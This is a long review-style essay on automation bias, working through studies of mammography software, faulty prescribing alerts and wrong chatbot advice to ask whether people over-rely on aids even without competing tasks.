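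People weighed conflicting information well when it was directly in front of them. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer indicated that one engine was on fire and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. They did not have to search for information or do another task at the same time, and a wrong answer had no consequences. Skitka concluded that commission errors occur because people act before looking at the other information, not because they see it and discount it. The space-capsule results suggest that people can also look at the information without taking it in.

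A purely economic account can explain why busy people look at reliable automation less often, why they skip the longer checks, and why a recent failure makes them more careful. It does not easily explain why some people give up accuracy for no visible gain, and still less easily why others make every check and follow the aid anyway. Competing tasks may contribute to these lapses too, perhaps by leaving people too little attention to think about what they see. None of the experiments with the space capsule or the joystick tested this by removing the other tasks. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had no competing task, and some made similar errors after consulting a drug reference.

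## The 2017 review that found automation bias in single tasks

Lyell and Coiera reviewed published research to find out what happens when people have only one task. They searched nine databases for work from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers, of which 40 met their criteria. Only six of the 40 were about health care.

To qualify, a study had to report errors by people who did a task with automation. They also had to be able to do the task by hand and verify the automation's output. These two conditions exclude cases where people have no choice but to trust the aid. For example, someone who relies on a translation program for a language they can't read will repeat its mistakes, but not because they neglected to check.

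Lyell and Coiera grouped the tasks in these studies and recorded the type of automation and whether people were multitasking. In the 1993 flight simulator, for example, people with all three tasks were multitasking, while people with only the gauges were not. Lyell and Coiera then rated each task for verification complexity, or how hard it is to check the aid's output.

### Why some outputs are harder to check

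Earlier researchers had often measured the difficulty of a task by the share of people who got it right, which made it circular to explain errors by difficulty. Verification complexity avoids this problem because one can list the steps in a check without knowing how many people got it wrong. Sintchenko and Coiera, in *Which clinical decisions benefit from automation?*, took a similar approach to medical decisions and counted the elementary steps in each.

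The 1993 gauges are easy to check. A person reads each pointer and compares it with the middle of the scale, which is two steps per gauge, or eight for all four. A practiced person can probably take in all four at a glance.

Checking software that reads mammograms, which are X-rays of the breasts, is hard. Each patient has four images, two views of each breast. To check that the software has missed nothing, a doctor has to search all four, match the two views of each breast, and compare the left breast with the right. If three spots look odd, the doctor must decide what each one is and how suspicious it looks, and then whether the patient needs more tests. That makes roughly 14 steps, though the count depends on how finely one divides them. It also understates the difference from the gauges, because searching a single image for a faint mass takes far more skill than reading a pointer.

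A task can also be hard to do but easy to check. Finding the clause in a lease that bans pets may take a long search, but once a program cites the clause, the tenant can read it in a minute. If the program instead reports that the lease has no such clause, the tenant can confirm this only by reading the whole lease. When an aid finds nothing, a full check usually means doing the whole task again, which may be one reason omission errors are hard to prevent.

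Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, contrary to the prevailing view in human factors. Most of these tasks involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and verifying the automation's output was complex. One sound example would be enough to refute the strict view that automation bias occurs only during multi-tasking.

### Cancers that the software missed

In breast screening, trained readers look at mammograms and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied readers who used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks areas that might be cancer. The marks are meant only to draw attention, and the reader has to judge what each marked area is.

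In an earlier British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without this CAD software. On average, the software did not significantly change how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But it missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to show how its misses affected readers.

Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places in 11 cases and nothing in the other nine. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with CAD as their only task. They were instructed to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, and nobody told them that CAD would miss so many cancers this time.

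These readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when readers used CAD in the trial. The experimenters showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD to find out whether the new cancers were harder to see.

| What CAD had done | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% | 9 points (not significant) |
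| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% | 25 points |

The cancers that CAD left unmarked were hard to see, and readers missed 54% of them even without CAD. With CAD they missed 79%, so the automation-induced error is the difference of 25 percentage points.

Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and their judgments suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. These six would fail Lyell and Coiera's test, since no reader could have verified CAD's output. When they are excluded, detection of the unmarked cancers was 33% with CAD and 54% without it, which is still a highly significant difference. But this difference is based on only five cancers, so its size could be quite different for others.

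### Whether the software caused the difference

The experimenters decided to run the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The table shows that readers with CAD did worse even on the cancers that CAD had marked correctly. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, 10% compared with 14%, although neither difference was significant. The readers with CAD, who were the first group, may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

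As a rough calculation, suppose reluctance reduced the odds of recall by the same factor for every cancer as for the correctly marked ones. Recall would then fall from 66% to about 48% for cancers marked in the wrong place, and from 46% to about 29% for unmarked ones. The actual figures with CAD were 53% and 21%, so reluctance could explain all of the first difference and about two-thirds of the second. This estimate is shaky because it depends on a nonsignificant difference in ten cases, and CAD itself may have made readers reluctant. Even so, the 2004 comparison is weaker evidence than one would expect from its very low p-values.

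Studies that compare the same readers with and without CAD avoid this problem. *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes their analysis of 5,839 reports that the 50 readers in the original trial had written about the cancer cases. With CAD, readers were less likely to notice cancers it had not marked or consider them malignant, and more likely to classify harmless features as cancer when CAD had marked them. The chapter also describes a study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, with and without CAD. With CAD, they caught more of the visible cancers it marked and fewer of those it did not.

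Differences between groups of readers can't explain these results. Together with the 2004 experiment, these results are good evidence that automation-induced errors occur in a single task, at least when checking is as hard as it is in mammography. The average in the trial showed no effect because harm from incorrect marks and help from correct ones roughly canceled out.

### Looking less or deciding differently

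The readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, and their experience in the trial gave them some reason to. About a third of the trial cases had cancer, but in each set of 60, only one or two of the 7 to 13 unmarked cases (roughly 15%) did. In the new cases, the figure was 33%. Some readers seem not to have noticed that CAD was now missing far more cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier.

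Readers may instead have seen the cancer but judged it differently. A reader working alone might recall a patient with an ambiguous spot, but with CAD available, the same reader might wait to see whether CAD marks the spot and let it go if it doesn't. Such a reader has searched as carefully as ever but has used the software to settle a doubt, which it was not designed to do. In another study of the same software, quoted in the handbook chapter, one reader described a case where "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

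Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that people are too quick to blame such errors on complacency. They found signs of automation bias even among readers who said they distrusted the software. Many of CAD's marks are false, and dismissing them can take time and attention away from the rest of the image. The aid then raises the workload, although the reader still has only one task.

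The remedy depends on the explanation. Requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the marks might stop them from ending the search early. But it might not help a reader who has become more willing to record "no recall" because CAD will provide a second look, and the extra step could add to the time pressure.

More recent software has not removed the problem. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an editorial on a study of AI in mammography, in which Paola Clauser noted that experienced radiologists judged the AI's false alarms well but tended to be misled when it missed a cancer. This fits the difference in verification complexity, because a radiologist can reject a false alarm by examining one marked area but has to search every image to find a missed cancer.

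### How several easy tasks could add up to one hard task

Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias depends on the cognitive load people experience in decision tasks. On this view, competing tasks matter because they add to the load, and a single task can produce the same load if the automation's output is hard enough to check.

Suppose that watching the 1993 gauges takes 2 units of effort, steering takes 4, managing fuel takes 4, and checking a mammogram takes 10. Suppose also that people start to neglect checks when the total exceeds 8. Someone who only watches gauges is well under the limit. Someone with all three flight tasks reaches 10, and so does a doctor whose only task is checking a mammogram. The gauges-only and mammography results would then not conflict, because only the mammogram is demanding enough to exceed the limit as a single task.

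The proposal fits some of the experiments better than others.

| Experiment | Tasks | Checking | Result | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 gauges only | One | Easy | Almost no misses | Good |
| 1993 gauges, steering and fuel | Three | Easy for the gauges | Two-thirds of failures missed under constant reliability | Good |
| 1989 air traffic | One | Fairly hard | Slower response to the early failure, no clear rise in misses | Partial |
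| 2004 mammography | One | Hard | 25 points more unmarked cancers missed | Good |
| 1996 size judgment | One | Easy | More than half of failures missed | Poor |

The misses in the size judgment task from *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* are hard to explain by load. The load was low throughout, so the proposal predicts few misses at any point in the session. A defender could attribute the misses to an ordinary vigilance decrement, but then load would explain only some of the errors people make with automation.

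Load also can't explain why varying the aid's reliability helped so much in 1993, and it doesn't easily explain why drivers' hazard detection declined faster when the car steered. Lyell and colleagues expected task complexity and interruptions to affect automation bias in their later prescribing experiment, but they found no effect of either.

The mammography trial offers some support from within a single task. According to the handbook chapter, CAD tended to help readers catch the easier cancers but hinder them on the harder ones. The best readers accounted for most of the extra misses on hard cancers, because weaker readers would have missed those cancers anyway. This would be expected if people rely on an aid most when they find it hardest to judge for themselves. But the researchers measured difficulty by how many readers got a case wrong, not by how many steps a check took, and a subtle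 cancer may need no more steps than an obvious one.

### How far the review's evidence goes

The review's inclusion criteria limit what it can show about verification complexity. All 40 papers reported errors, so the review can show that errors happen in single tasks but not how often. It would have left out an experiment in which people had one easy task and made no mistakes. If the proposal is right, such experiments should exist, and they would be some of the best evidence for it. Without them, the link between single-task errors and hard checks could reflect what researchers chose to study. If nearly all single-task studies involve diagnosis, which is usually hard to check, then nearly all the single-task errors will come from tasks with hard checks, whatever causes the errors.

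For the same reason, the review can't separate the effect of verification complexity from that of task type. Diagnostic aids usually offer an answer, whereas monitoring aids mostly stay silent until something happens. People may find an explicit answer persuasive even when it is easy to check. To isolate the effect of verification complexity, an experimenter would have to keep the aid and its advice the same and change only the number of steps needed to check that advice.

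Lyell and Coiera also rated tasks from experiments whose results were already public. A rater who knows that half the participants failed may well see more steps in a task. Deciding whether people were multitasking can be just as difficult, as Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 task shows. A demanding job with several parts could count as a single task with high verification complexity or as several simpler tasks, and the choice would affect whether the result supports the claim that automation-induced errors occur in single tasks.

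The shortage of comparisons with a control condition, which Lyell and Coiera acknowledge, is more serious. It makes hard tasks, on which their conclusion depends, look more prone to automation bias than they are, because people make many mistakes on those tasks even without an aid. For example, Alberdi and colleagues' first group missed 79% of the cancers that CAD left unmarked. Without a control group, a reader might have blamed CAD for the full 79%, about three times the 25 percentage points that the comparison supports. The same mistake would have made little difference for the 1993 gauges, where people with no other task caught almost everything.

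The studies reported their results differently, so we can't simply average them. The 1993 experiment measured the share of many failures that each person caught, while the space-capsule experiments measured the share of people who followed one wrong diagnosis. We therefore can't tell from the review how large automation bias is in single tasks or whether it is smaller than in multi-task conditions.

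These problems weaken the review's explanation more than its central finding. A few good single-task studies are enough to show that automation bias is not unique to multitasking, and there are some in mammography. To show that verification complexity is what matters, the review would need a fair comparison of easy and hard tasks, which the 40 papers don't provide.

### The 2012 review and the two meanings of overreliance

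An earlier review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), had already treated competing work as one influence among several. It drew on several research fields but concentrated on health care, and it listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that influence automation bias by straining people's mental resources. All three can occur in a single task, such as reading a large batch of mammograms to a deadline.

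Goddard and colleagues' task complexity is broader than Lyell and Coiera's verification complexity, because it covers the work itself as well as the check. Both reviews say that competing tasks can make automation bias worse, but neither treats them as necessary for it. Goddard and colleagues also considered remedies that would help someone with only one task, such as showing how confident the aid is or having it provide information instead of a recommendation.

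*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, ties complacency to multiple-task load but sets no such limit on automation bias, so it does not clearly contradict these findings. Lyell and Coiera found single-task errors mostly in diagnosis, where an aid gives advice and "bias" is the natural term. Both reviews could be right if people with one task monitor simple gauges closely but still accept wrong advice that is hard to check.

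But automation bias and complacency are hard to separate. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people rely on the aid's alerts, or lack of alerts, without consulting easily available evidence. In the strong form, they follow the aid despite knowing about contrary evidence. They point out that the weak form resembles complacency. If a radiologist with no other task sees no marks and cuts the search short, that is weak automation bias, but it is also too little checking, which the 2010 review says occurs under multiple-task load. If the radiologist studies a spot and dismisses it because CAD did not mark it, that is closer to the strong form and does not contradict the 2010 review's claim about complacency.

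Part of the dispute is about words, and the rest is about whether people with a single task check less when they have an aid. One sign that they do is that drivers looked at billboards more when the car was automated. The mammography results can't settle the question because a recall decision doesn't show how thoroughly the reader searched the film. Settling it requires a record of what people looked at with and without the aid, such as the prescribing experiment's log of drug references.

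## Prescribing with faulty alerts and no competing task

Unlike most of the reviewed studies, the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues compared errors on the same items with and without an aid, and logged what participants looked up before they decided. The participants had no other task and no time limit, so competing tasks can't explain any harm from the aid.

### The patients and the alerts

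One hundred and twenty students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient, for example because the dose was too high or it interacted with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine mistakes as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students had to prescribe everything on the list except medicines they believed to be mistakes.

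For three of the patients, the alerts worked correctly and appeared only when the student entered the dangerous medicine. For another three, the alerts were faulty, appearing for a safe medicine but not for the dangerous one. A student could therefore make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine and a commission error by leaving out the safe one. For the last three, the alerts were off, and the students knew this.

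Each set of three included a simple scenario, a simple scenario with an interruption, and a complex scenario. The simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result. The complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. The interruption came while the student was reading about a drug. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before going on.

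Students could open a standard drug reference from the order screen, the medication chart or the alert. The reference contained enough information to identify every mistake and refute every false alert. The experimenters told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and trust the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

Each student received scenarios randomly assigned to have faulty alerts, correct alerts or no alerts. Across the group, the same dangerous medicines appeared under all three conditions, so the scenarios without alerts provide a sound baseline for unaided prescribing. The 2004 mammography experiment had no such random assignment.

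Students entered and checked the orders in turn and at their own pace, so the two steps did not compete for attention, although a defender of the multi-task view could count them as separate tasks. A half-finished prescription stays as it is while the student reads, unlike the drifting circle in the 1993 simulator.

### Errors with and without alerts

| Error and scenario | No alerts | Faulty alerts | Automation-induced error |
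|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 33.3 points |
| Omission, simple with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 24.5 points |
| Omission, complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 26.7 points |
| Commission, simple | 3.3% | 69.2% | 65.8 points |
| Commission, simple with interruption | 6.0% | 59.5% | 53.5 points |
| Commission, complex | 12.5% | 64.2% | 51.7 points |

The last column can differ by a tenth of a point from the other two because of rounding. All six differences remain statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

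The simple scenario without an interruption is the best test of the strict multi-task view, which predicts almost no difference when people have one light task. Students prescribed 33 percentage points more of the dangerous medicines with faulty alerts than with no alerts (rough 95% confidence interval 22 to 45 points). This is the clearest evidence of an automation-induced error from any single-task experiment described so far.

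Commission errors are even more frequent, and nearly all of them come from the false alerts. In 13 of the 240 uninterrupted scenarios with faulty alerts, the false alert never appeared, presumably because the student never entered the medicine. These cases count as commission errors although no alert caused them. Subtracting the baseline corrects for this, since students also left out the safe medicine in 19 of the 240 uninterrupted scenarios without alerts.

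Students who received correct alerts missed only about 8% of the dangerous medicines. Half of the aided scenarios had faulty alerts, but students still missed fewer dangerous medicines with the alerts on (about 43%) than with them off (49%). However, the alerts also led them to withhold many safe medicines.

### Whether a heavier load made the effect larger

In the table, automation-induced errors are less frequent in the complex and interrupted scenarios, where they should have been more frequent if they come from having too much to attend to. Between the simple and complex scenarios, automation-induced omission errors fell by 6.7 points and commission errors by 14.2.

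The estimates of these falls have wide margins of error. For omission errors, a rough interval for the change runs from a 23-point fall to a 10-point rise, so a modest increase with complexity is still possible. For commission errors, it runs from a 28-point fall to almost no change. Lyell and colleagues compared error rates in simple and complex scenarios separately for each kind of alert, and found no significant difference with faulty alerts.

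The interrupted scenarios are harder to compare because that part of the analysis excluded students who never triggered the interruption. This removed 36 of the 120 students from the condition without alerts but only four from the condition with faulty alerts, so the two percentages come from partly different groups of students.

Lyell and colleagues suspected that their complex scenarios were not complex enough, because students without alerts missed 48.3% of the dangerous medicines in them and 45.8% in the simple ones. But two results suggest that the extra material did make the work harder. Students rated the complex scenarios as significantly more demanding, and without alerts they withheld safe medicines significantly more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 3.3%. Automation-induced errors did not increase with this added load.

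Verification also became more complex. To rule out harmful interactions, a student has to consider three pairs when there are three medicines, but 28 pairs when there are eight. If, as Lyell and Coiera propose, people rely more on aids whose output is hard to check, students should make more errors in the complex scenarios. Bailey and Scerbo had found such a pattern among people monitoring aircraft displays.

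*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* suggests that the proposal could still hold if complexity matters only up to a threshold, and even the simple scenarios were already above it. This is possible, but the experiment can't test it without an easier version, which might display the maximum safe dose beside each order so that checking would take one glance.

Another possibility is that the mistakes in the complex scenarios were more obvious, which could have hidden the effect of complexity. Six of the nine scenarios were always simple and three were always complex, and each had its own mistake. Students may have known the mistakes in the three complex scenarios well from their training. The comparison between faulty alerts and no alerts does not have this problem, because every scenario appeared in both conditions.

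### What the students looked up

The system recorded which entries in the drug reference each student opened. The 2019 paper used these records to study checking, but left out the interrupted scenarios because the interruption came during a check.

| Dangerous medicine | No alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Students opened its entry | 47.1% | 15.4% |
| Missed the mistake after opening the entry | 35.4% | 45.9% |
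| Missed the mistake without opening the entry | 57.5% | 82.8% |

With faulty alerts, students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine only a third as often as they did with no alerts. The drop was about as large in the simple scenarios (34 points) as in the complex ones (29 points). The students had no other task, and the experimenters had told them always to double-check. Their behavior would ordinarily be called complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey said in their 2010 review occurs under multiple-task load.

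The students still did some checking. When a false alert appeared, they opened the entry for the flagged medicine 48.9% of the time, about as often as unaided students looked up the dangerous medicine. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts and 27% when the alerts were faulty, a much smaller drop than the one in the table. Students seem to have largely checked the medicines the alerts flagged and neglected the rest.

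Less checking accounts for a minority of the extra omission errors. If students with faulty alerts had opened the right entry only 15.4% of the time but had otherwise been as accurate as unaided students, they would have missed 54% of the mistakes (0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5%). Unaided students missed 47%, and students with faulty alerts actually missed 77%. On this calculation, fewer lookups explain about 7 of the 30 extra percentage points. Starting instead from the error rates with faulty alerts and changing only the lookups gives about 12.

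Most of the remaining harm occurred among students who never opened the entry. Without alerts, 42.5% of such students still avoided the dangerous medicine, presumably because they knew about the danger or worked it out from the patient's history. With faulty alerts, only 17.2% did. Students given faulty alerts may have thought less about medicines that had raised no alert, but the log can't confirm this because it records only what students opened. Another possible explanation is that, without alerts, more of the students who skipped the entry did so because they already knew the answer.

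### Errors after opening the right entry

Nearly half of the students who opened the right entry with faulty alerts still prescribed the dangerous medicine. The paper compares this to the "looking but not seeing" of the students who misread the space capsule's instruments. But 35% of unaided students who opened the right entry made the same mistake, so automation isn't needed to explain most of these errors. Students could have skimmed a long entry or failed to connect it to the patient. The difference of about 10 points could also be chance, because the group with faulty alerts includes only 37 students' checks.

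The false alerts provide stronger evidence of automation bias. Students who opened the entry for the flagged medicine found nothing to support the alert, yet 51 of 111 (45.9%) still withheld the medicine. Without alerts, students withheld the same medicines 8% of the time. That baseline includes students who did not open the entry, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

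These 51 cases are commission errors even under the strict definition, because the students had opened information that contradicted the alert. The other 96 commission errors came from students who had not opened the entry. In some of the 51 cases, the student may have understood the entry and withheld the medicine anyway as a precaution. Leaving out a medicine can feel safer than prescribing it, especially in a simulation where no patient goes untreated. Some students who overrode a false alert said they did so because the drug information listed no such interaction.

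Students also read less about each medicine when they had more to check. They spent 33.6% of their time on the reference in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. A simple scenario typically took 2 minutes 45 seconds and a complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent roughly 18 seconds reading about each medicine on a simple list and 8 seconds on a complex one. These estimates are approximate because they mix averages with medians and leave out scenarios in which the student read nothing. Even so, it is surprising that such a large reduction did not lead to clearly more misses.

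### Lower load among those who missed mistakes

The researchers' 2018 analysis of this experiment linked omission errors to lower reported load, but found no such link for commission errors.

Low load could result from not checking. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes subjective measures of load as mostly retrospective surveys of perceived workload or mental effort. A student who enters three prescriptions without reading about any of them makes little effort and would truthfully report a low load. Catching a mistake also adds work, because the student has to understand the problem and decide which medicine to leave out.

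Low load could also be a cause. A student who finds a scenario easy may see no reason to look anything up, and an alert system could make it feel easier still. The underload account of drivers' lapses is similar. A third factor, such as a lack of interest in the experiment, could also produce both the low load and the failure to look things up. Eleven of the 120 students never opened the reference in any of the scenarios that the 2019 paper analyzed.

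The complexity comparison helps to distinguish these explanations because the experimenters controlled how demanding each scenario was. If low load caused omission errors, students should have made clearly fewer in the complex scenarios. Their omission error rate there was 4 points lower with faulty alerts and 2.5 points higher with no alerts, and neither difference was significant. It therefore seems more likely that students reported low load because they had done little checking. However, the lack of a difference for commission errors doesn't fit this explanation well, since students who accepted false alerts had usually done less checking too.

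Either way, the 2018 result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that students missed mistakes because they were overloaded.

### Whether practicing clinicians would do the same

The students had limited experience. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and only 6% had previous training in electronic prescribing. Without alerts, they missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, even with a reference available and no time limit. Experienced doctors would probably recognize more of these medicines from memory, so a missing alert would be less likely to mislead them.

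Experience does not seem to remove the problem entirely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. That drop is smaller than the 60-point drop for inexperienced readers, but it was also measured without an unaided baseline.

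Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested 30 licensed pharmacists on a much easier check. The pharmacists decided whether a photograph of the pills in a bottle matched a reference photograph. They did this 100 times alone and 100 times with AI advice, which was wrong 21% of the time. For half of the pharmacists, the AI also displayed how certain it was.

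Without advice, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of the correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly advised them to reject a bottle, they accepted 86.2% if it displayed its certainty and 81.2% if it did not. The apparent commission effects are therefore 8 and 13 points, far below the students' 52 to 66. When the AI wrongly approved the wrong pills, pharmacists did about as well as without advice, but this result is very uncertain because each version of the AI made this mistake only twice per person.

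Even the 8 and 13 points may not come entirely from the advice. The pharmacists saw different medicines with and without the AI, and for the wrong advice, the experimenters used photographs that the AI had actually misidentified. Pills that an AI misidentifies may also be harder for people to tell apart.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, analyzed eye movements from the same experiment. Pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle no less often when they had the AI, and they looked at the two photographs for longer when its advice was wrong. The students, by contrast, looked up the dangerous medicine far less often when they had faulty alerts. The pharmacists had more experience, but they could also see their evidence the whole time, while the students had to open an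 entry and read it. The difference fits the idea that people keep checking when it is easy, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

### Faulty alerts in an artificial setting

No real patient could be harmed in the prescribing experiment, which may have made the students less careful. But no patient was at risk when the alerts were off either, so the lack of risk can't by itself explain why the students did worse with faulty alerts. It could still have changed the size of the effect, if people leave more of the work to an aid when nothing is at stake.

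The alerts were also wrong in half of the aided scenarios. A student who noticed this had good reason to stop relying on them, so a system that rarely fails might cause more omission errors each time it does. A false alert is probably less likely to cause a commission error in real prescribing systems, where clinicians frequently override alerts. A doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless warnings in a week would probably not obey two-thirds of the false ones.

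Another problem is that each faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false one. Every patient had exactly one dangerous medicine, and students may have come to expect this. After a false alert, they could have concluded that they had found the problem and stopped looking. Some of the omission errors would then be due to the false alert rather than the missing one. They would still be automation-induced, but an aid that gave no alert at all might cause fewer. In the 2004 mammography experiment, though, the absence of marks seemed to do more harm than wrong marks.

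### An interruption compared with a second task

The experiment shows that automation-induced errors can occur without a competing task. It provides much weaker evidence on whether a competing task makes them worse, because the only competing task it included was a brief interruption.

One interruption in a scenario of about three minutes is equivalent to 20 an hour, about twice the average of 9.7 that *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (2022) cites for emergency physicians. But the students could deal with the interruption, return to a screen that still showed their half-finished orders, and take as long as they liked to remember what they had been doing. A doctor who prescribes while listening to a nurse has to divide attention between the two, and may have no time to start again.

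Researchers have also had trouble finding a clear effect of interruptions on accuracy in other studies. The 2022 paper reports three experiments that failed to show that interruptions affect diagnosis. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a 2026 review, found that several studies linked interruptions to a higher workload, but only one linked them to a higher rate of errors. The students' results are therefore not unusual, but they aren't evidence that doing two things at once is harmless. To test that, the experimenters would have needed to give students a second task that continued while they prescribed, and to compare faulty alerts with no alerts both with and without that task.

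## AI advice with and without competing demands

Chat assistants answer almost any question, usually with reasons, and the user has to decide whether to believe the answer. Several experiments from 2026 gave people wrong answers from an AI system and also measured how people performed without it. In three of them, participants had no task besides answering questions. Few experiments add a competing demand, and those that do usually impose a deadline.

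### Watching a process and judging an answer

A pilot monitoring gauges has to watch a process continuously, because a failure can come at any moment and may last only a few seconds. Someone reading a chatbot's reply is instead judging a finished answer, which arrives on request and stays on the screen.

A second task should affect monitoring a system differently from judging an AI's answer. A pilot who looks away for 20 seconds can miss a ten-second failure altogether, but looking away from a chatbot's reply for that long only delays the reader. The attention explanation of the 1993 flight-simulator results therefore fits monitoring much better than judging. The danger in judging is that people accept an answer after too little thought, which can happen without any distraction.

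The air traffic, gauge and driving experiments tested watching. The mammography and prescribing experiments were closer to judging, although people also had to look for problems the aid had not flagged. The recent experiments on AI advice all test judging, and mostly measure commission errors. They are good evidence about automation bias, but they can't show whether someone overseeing a long-running AI system would notice that it had gone wrong.

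### Reasoning questions and a chatbot that is often wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each answered seven such questions. A control group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. For each question, hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants had no other task and no time limit.

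The control group, working without AI, answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Faulty AI therefore raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval 10 to 19).

This average includes people who never opened the chat. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the questions for which it was set to be wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't open it, the whole 14 points came from that 53%, or about 27 points per consultation.

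When people consulted the faulty chatbot, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents would count as following the advice.

The result fits poorly with the proposal that single-task errors come from output that is hard to check. Checking the 10-cent answer only requires adding a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat and noticing that the total is $1.20. Lyell and Coiera could reply that verification complexity includes reasoning as well as steps, and that the hard part is working out which sum to do. But people who get such questions wrong usually could have done the sum but didn't see a need for it, and a confident explanation from a chatbot probably makes them even less likely to see one.

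Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiment shows the adoption more clearly than the lack of scrutiny, because it didn't record how people checked the answers. Still, effort seems to matter. In another experiment, with 450 people online, participants who earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others.

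Payment and feedback also improved accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one question each participant answered unaided. Accuracy with faulty AI rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. The automation-induced error, measured as the gap between unaided accuracy and accuracy with faulty AI, was therefore about 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Payment and feedback reduced mistakes overall, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from faulty AI relative to having no AI.

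### Film details and the option of not answering

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The experimenters chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question and had no second task or deadline.

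When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. That is a loss of 18 points, but it leaves out much of the effect, because people with AI also stopped admitting that they didn't know. One of the larger experiments shows this clearly:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 28% | 11% |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% |
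| Wrong answer | 40% | 87% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 points, while right answers fell by 17 and the share of people declining to answer fell by 30. Whether all 47 points count as automation-induced errors depends on whether "I don't know" is already a mistake. The difference matters in practice because a tenant who doesn't know whether the lease allows pets will probably find out before getting a dog, but one who wrongly believes it does may not.

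People with AI also rated their confidence much higher, at 76 out of 100 on average compared with 30 for those without it. In another experiment the advice appeared automatically, and accuracy was 7% with it and 27% without it, so the harm doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

In the experiment shown in the table, small financial incentives reduced the harm from AI advice. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often. Their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%, while accuracy without AI barely changed.

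The answers to these questions are hard to check, unlike the answer to the bat-and-ball question. Someone who doesn't remember the film can check the advice only by looking elsewhere, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did. Lyell and Coiera's review would have excluded tasks that people could not do or check alone. But participants without AI got over a quarter of the answers right, so at least some participants with AI must have given up correct answers they could have reached without it.

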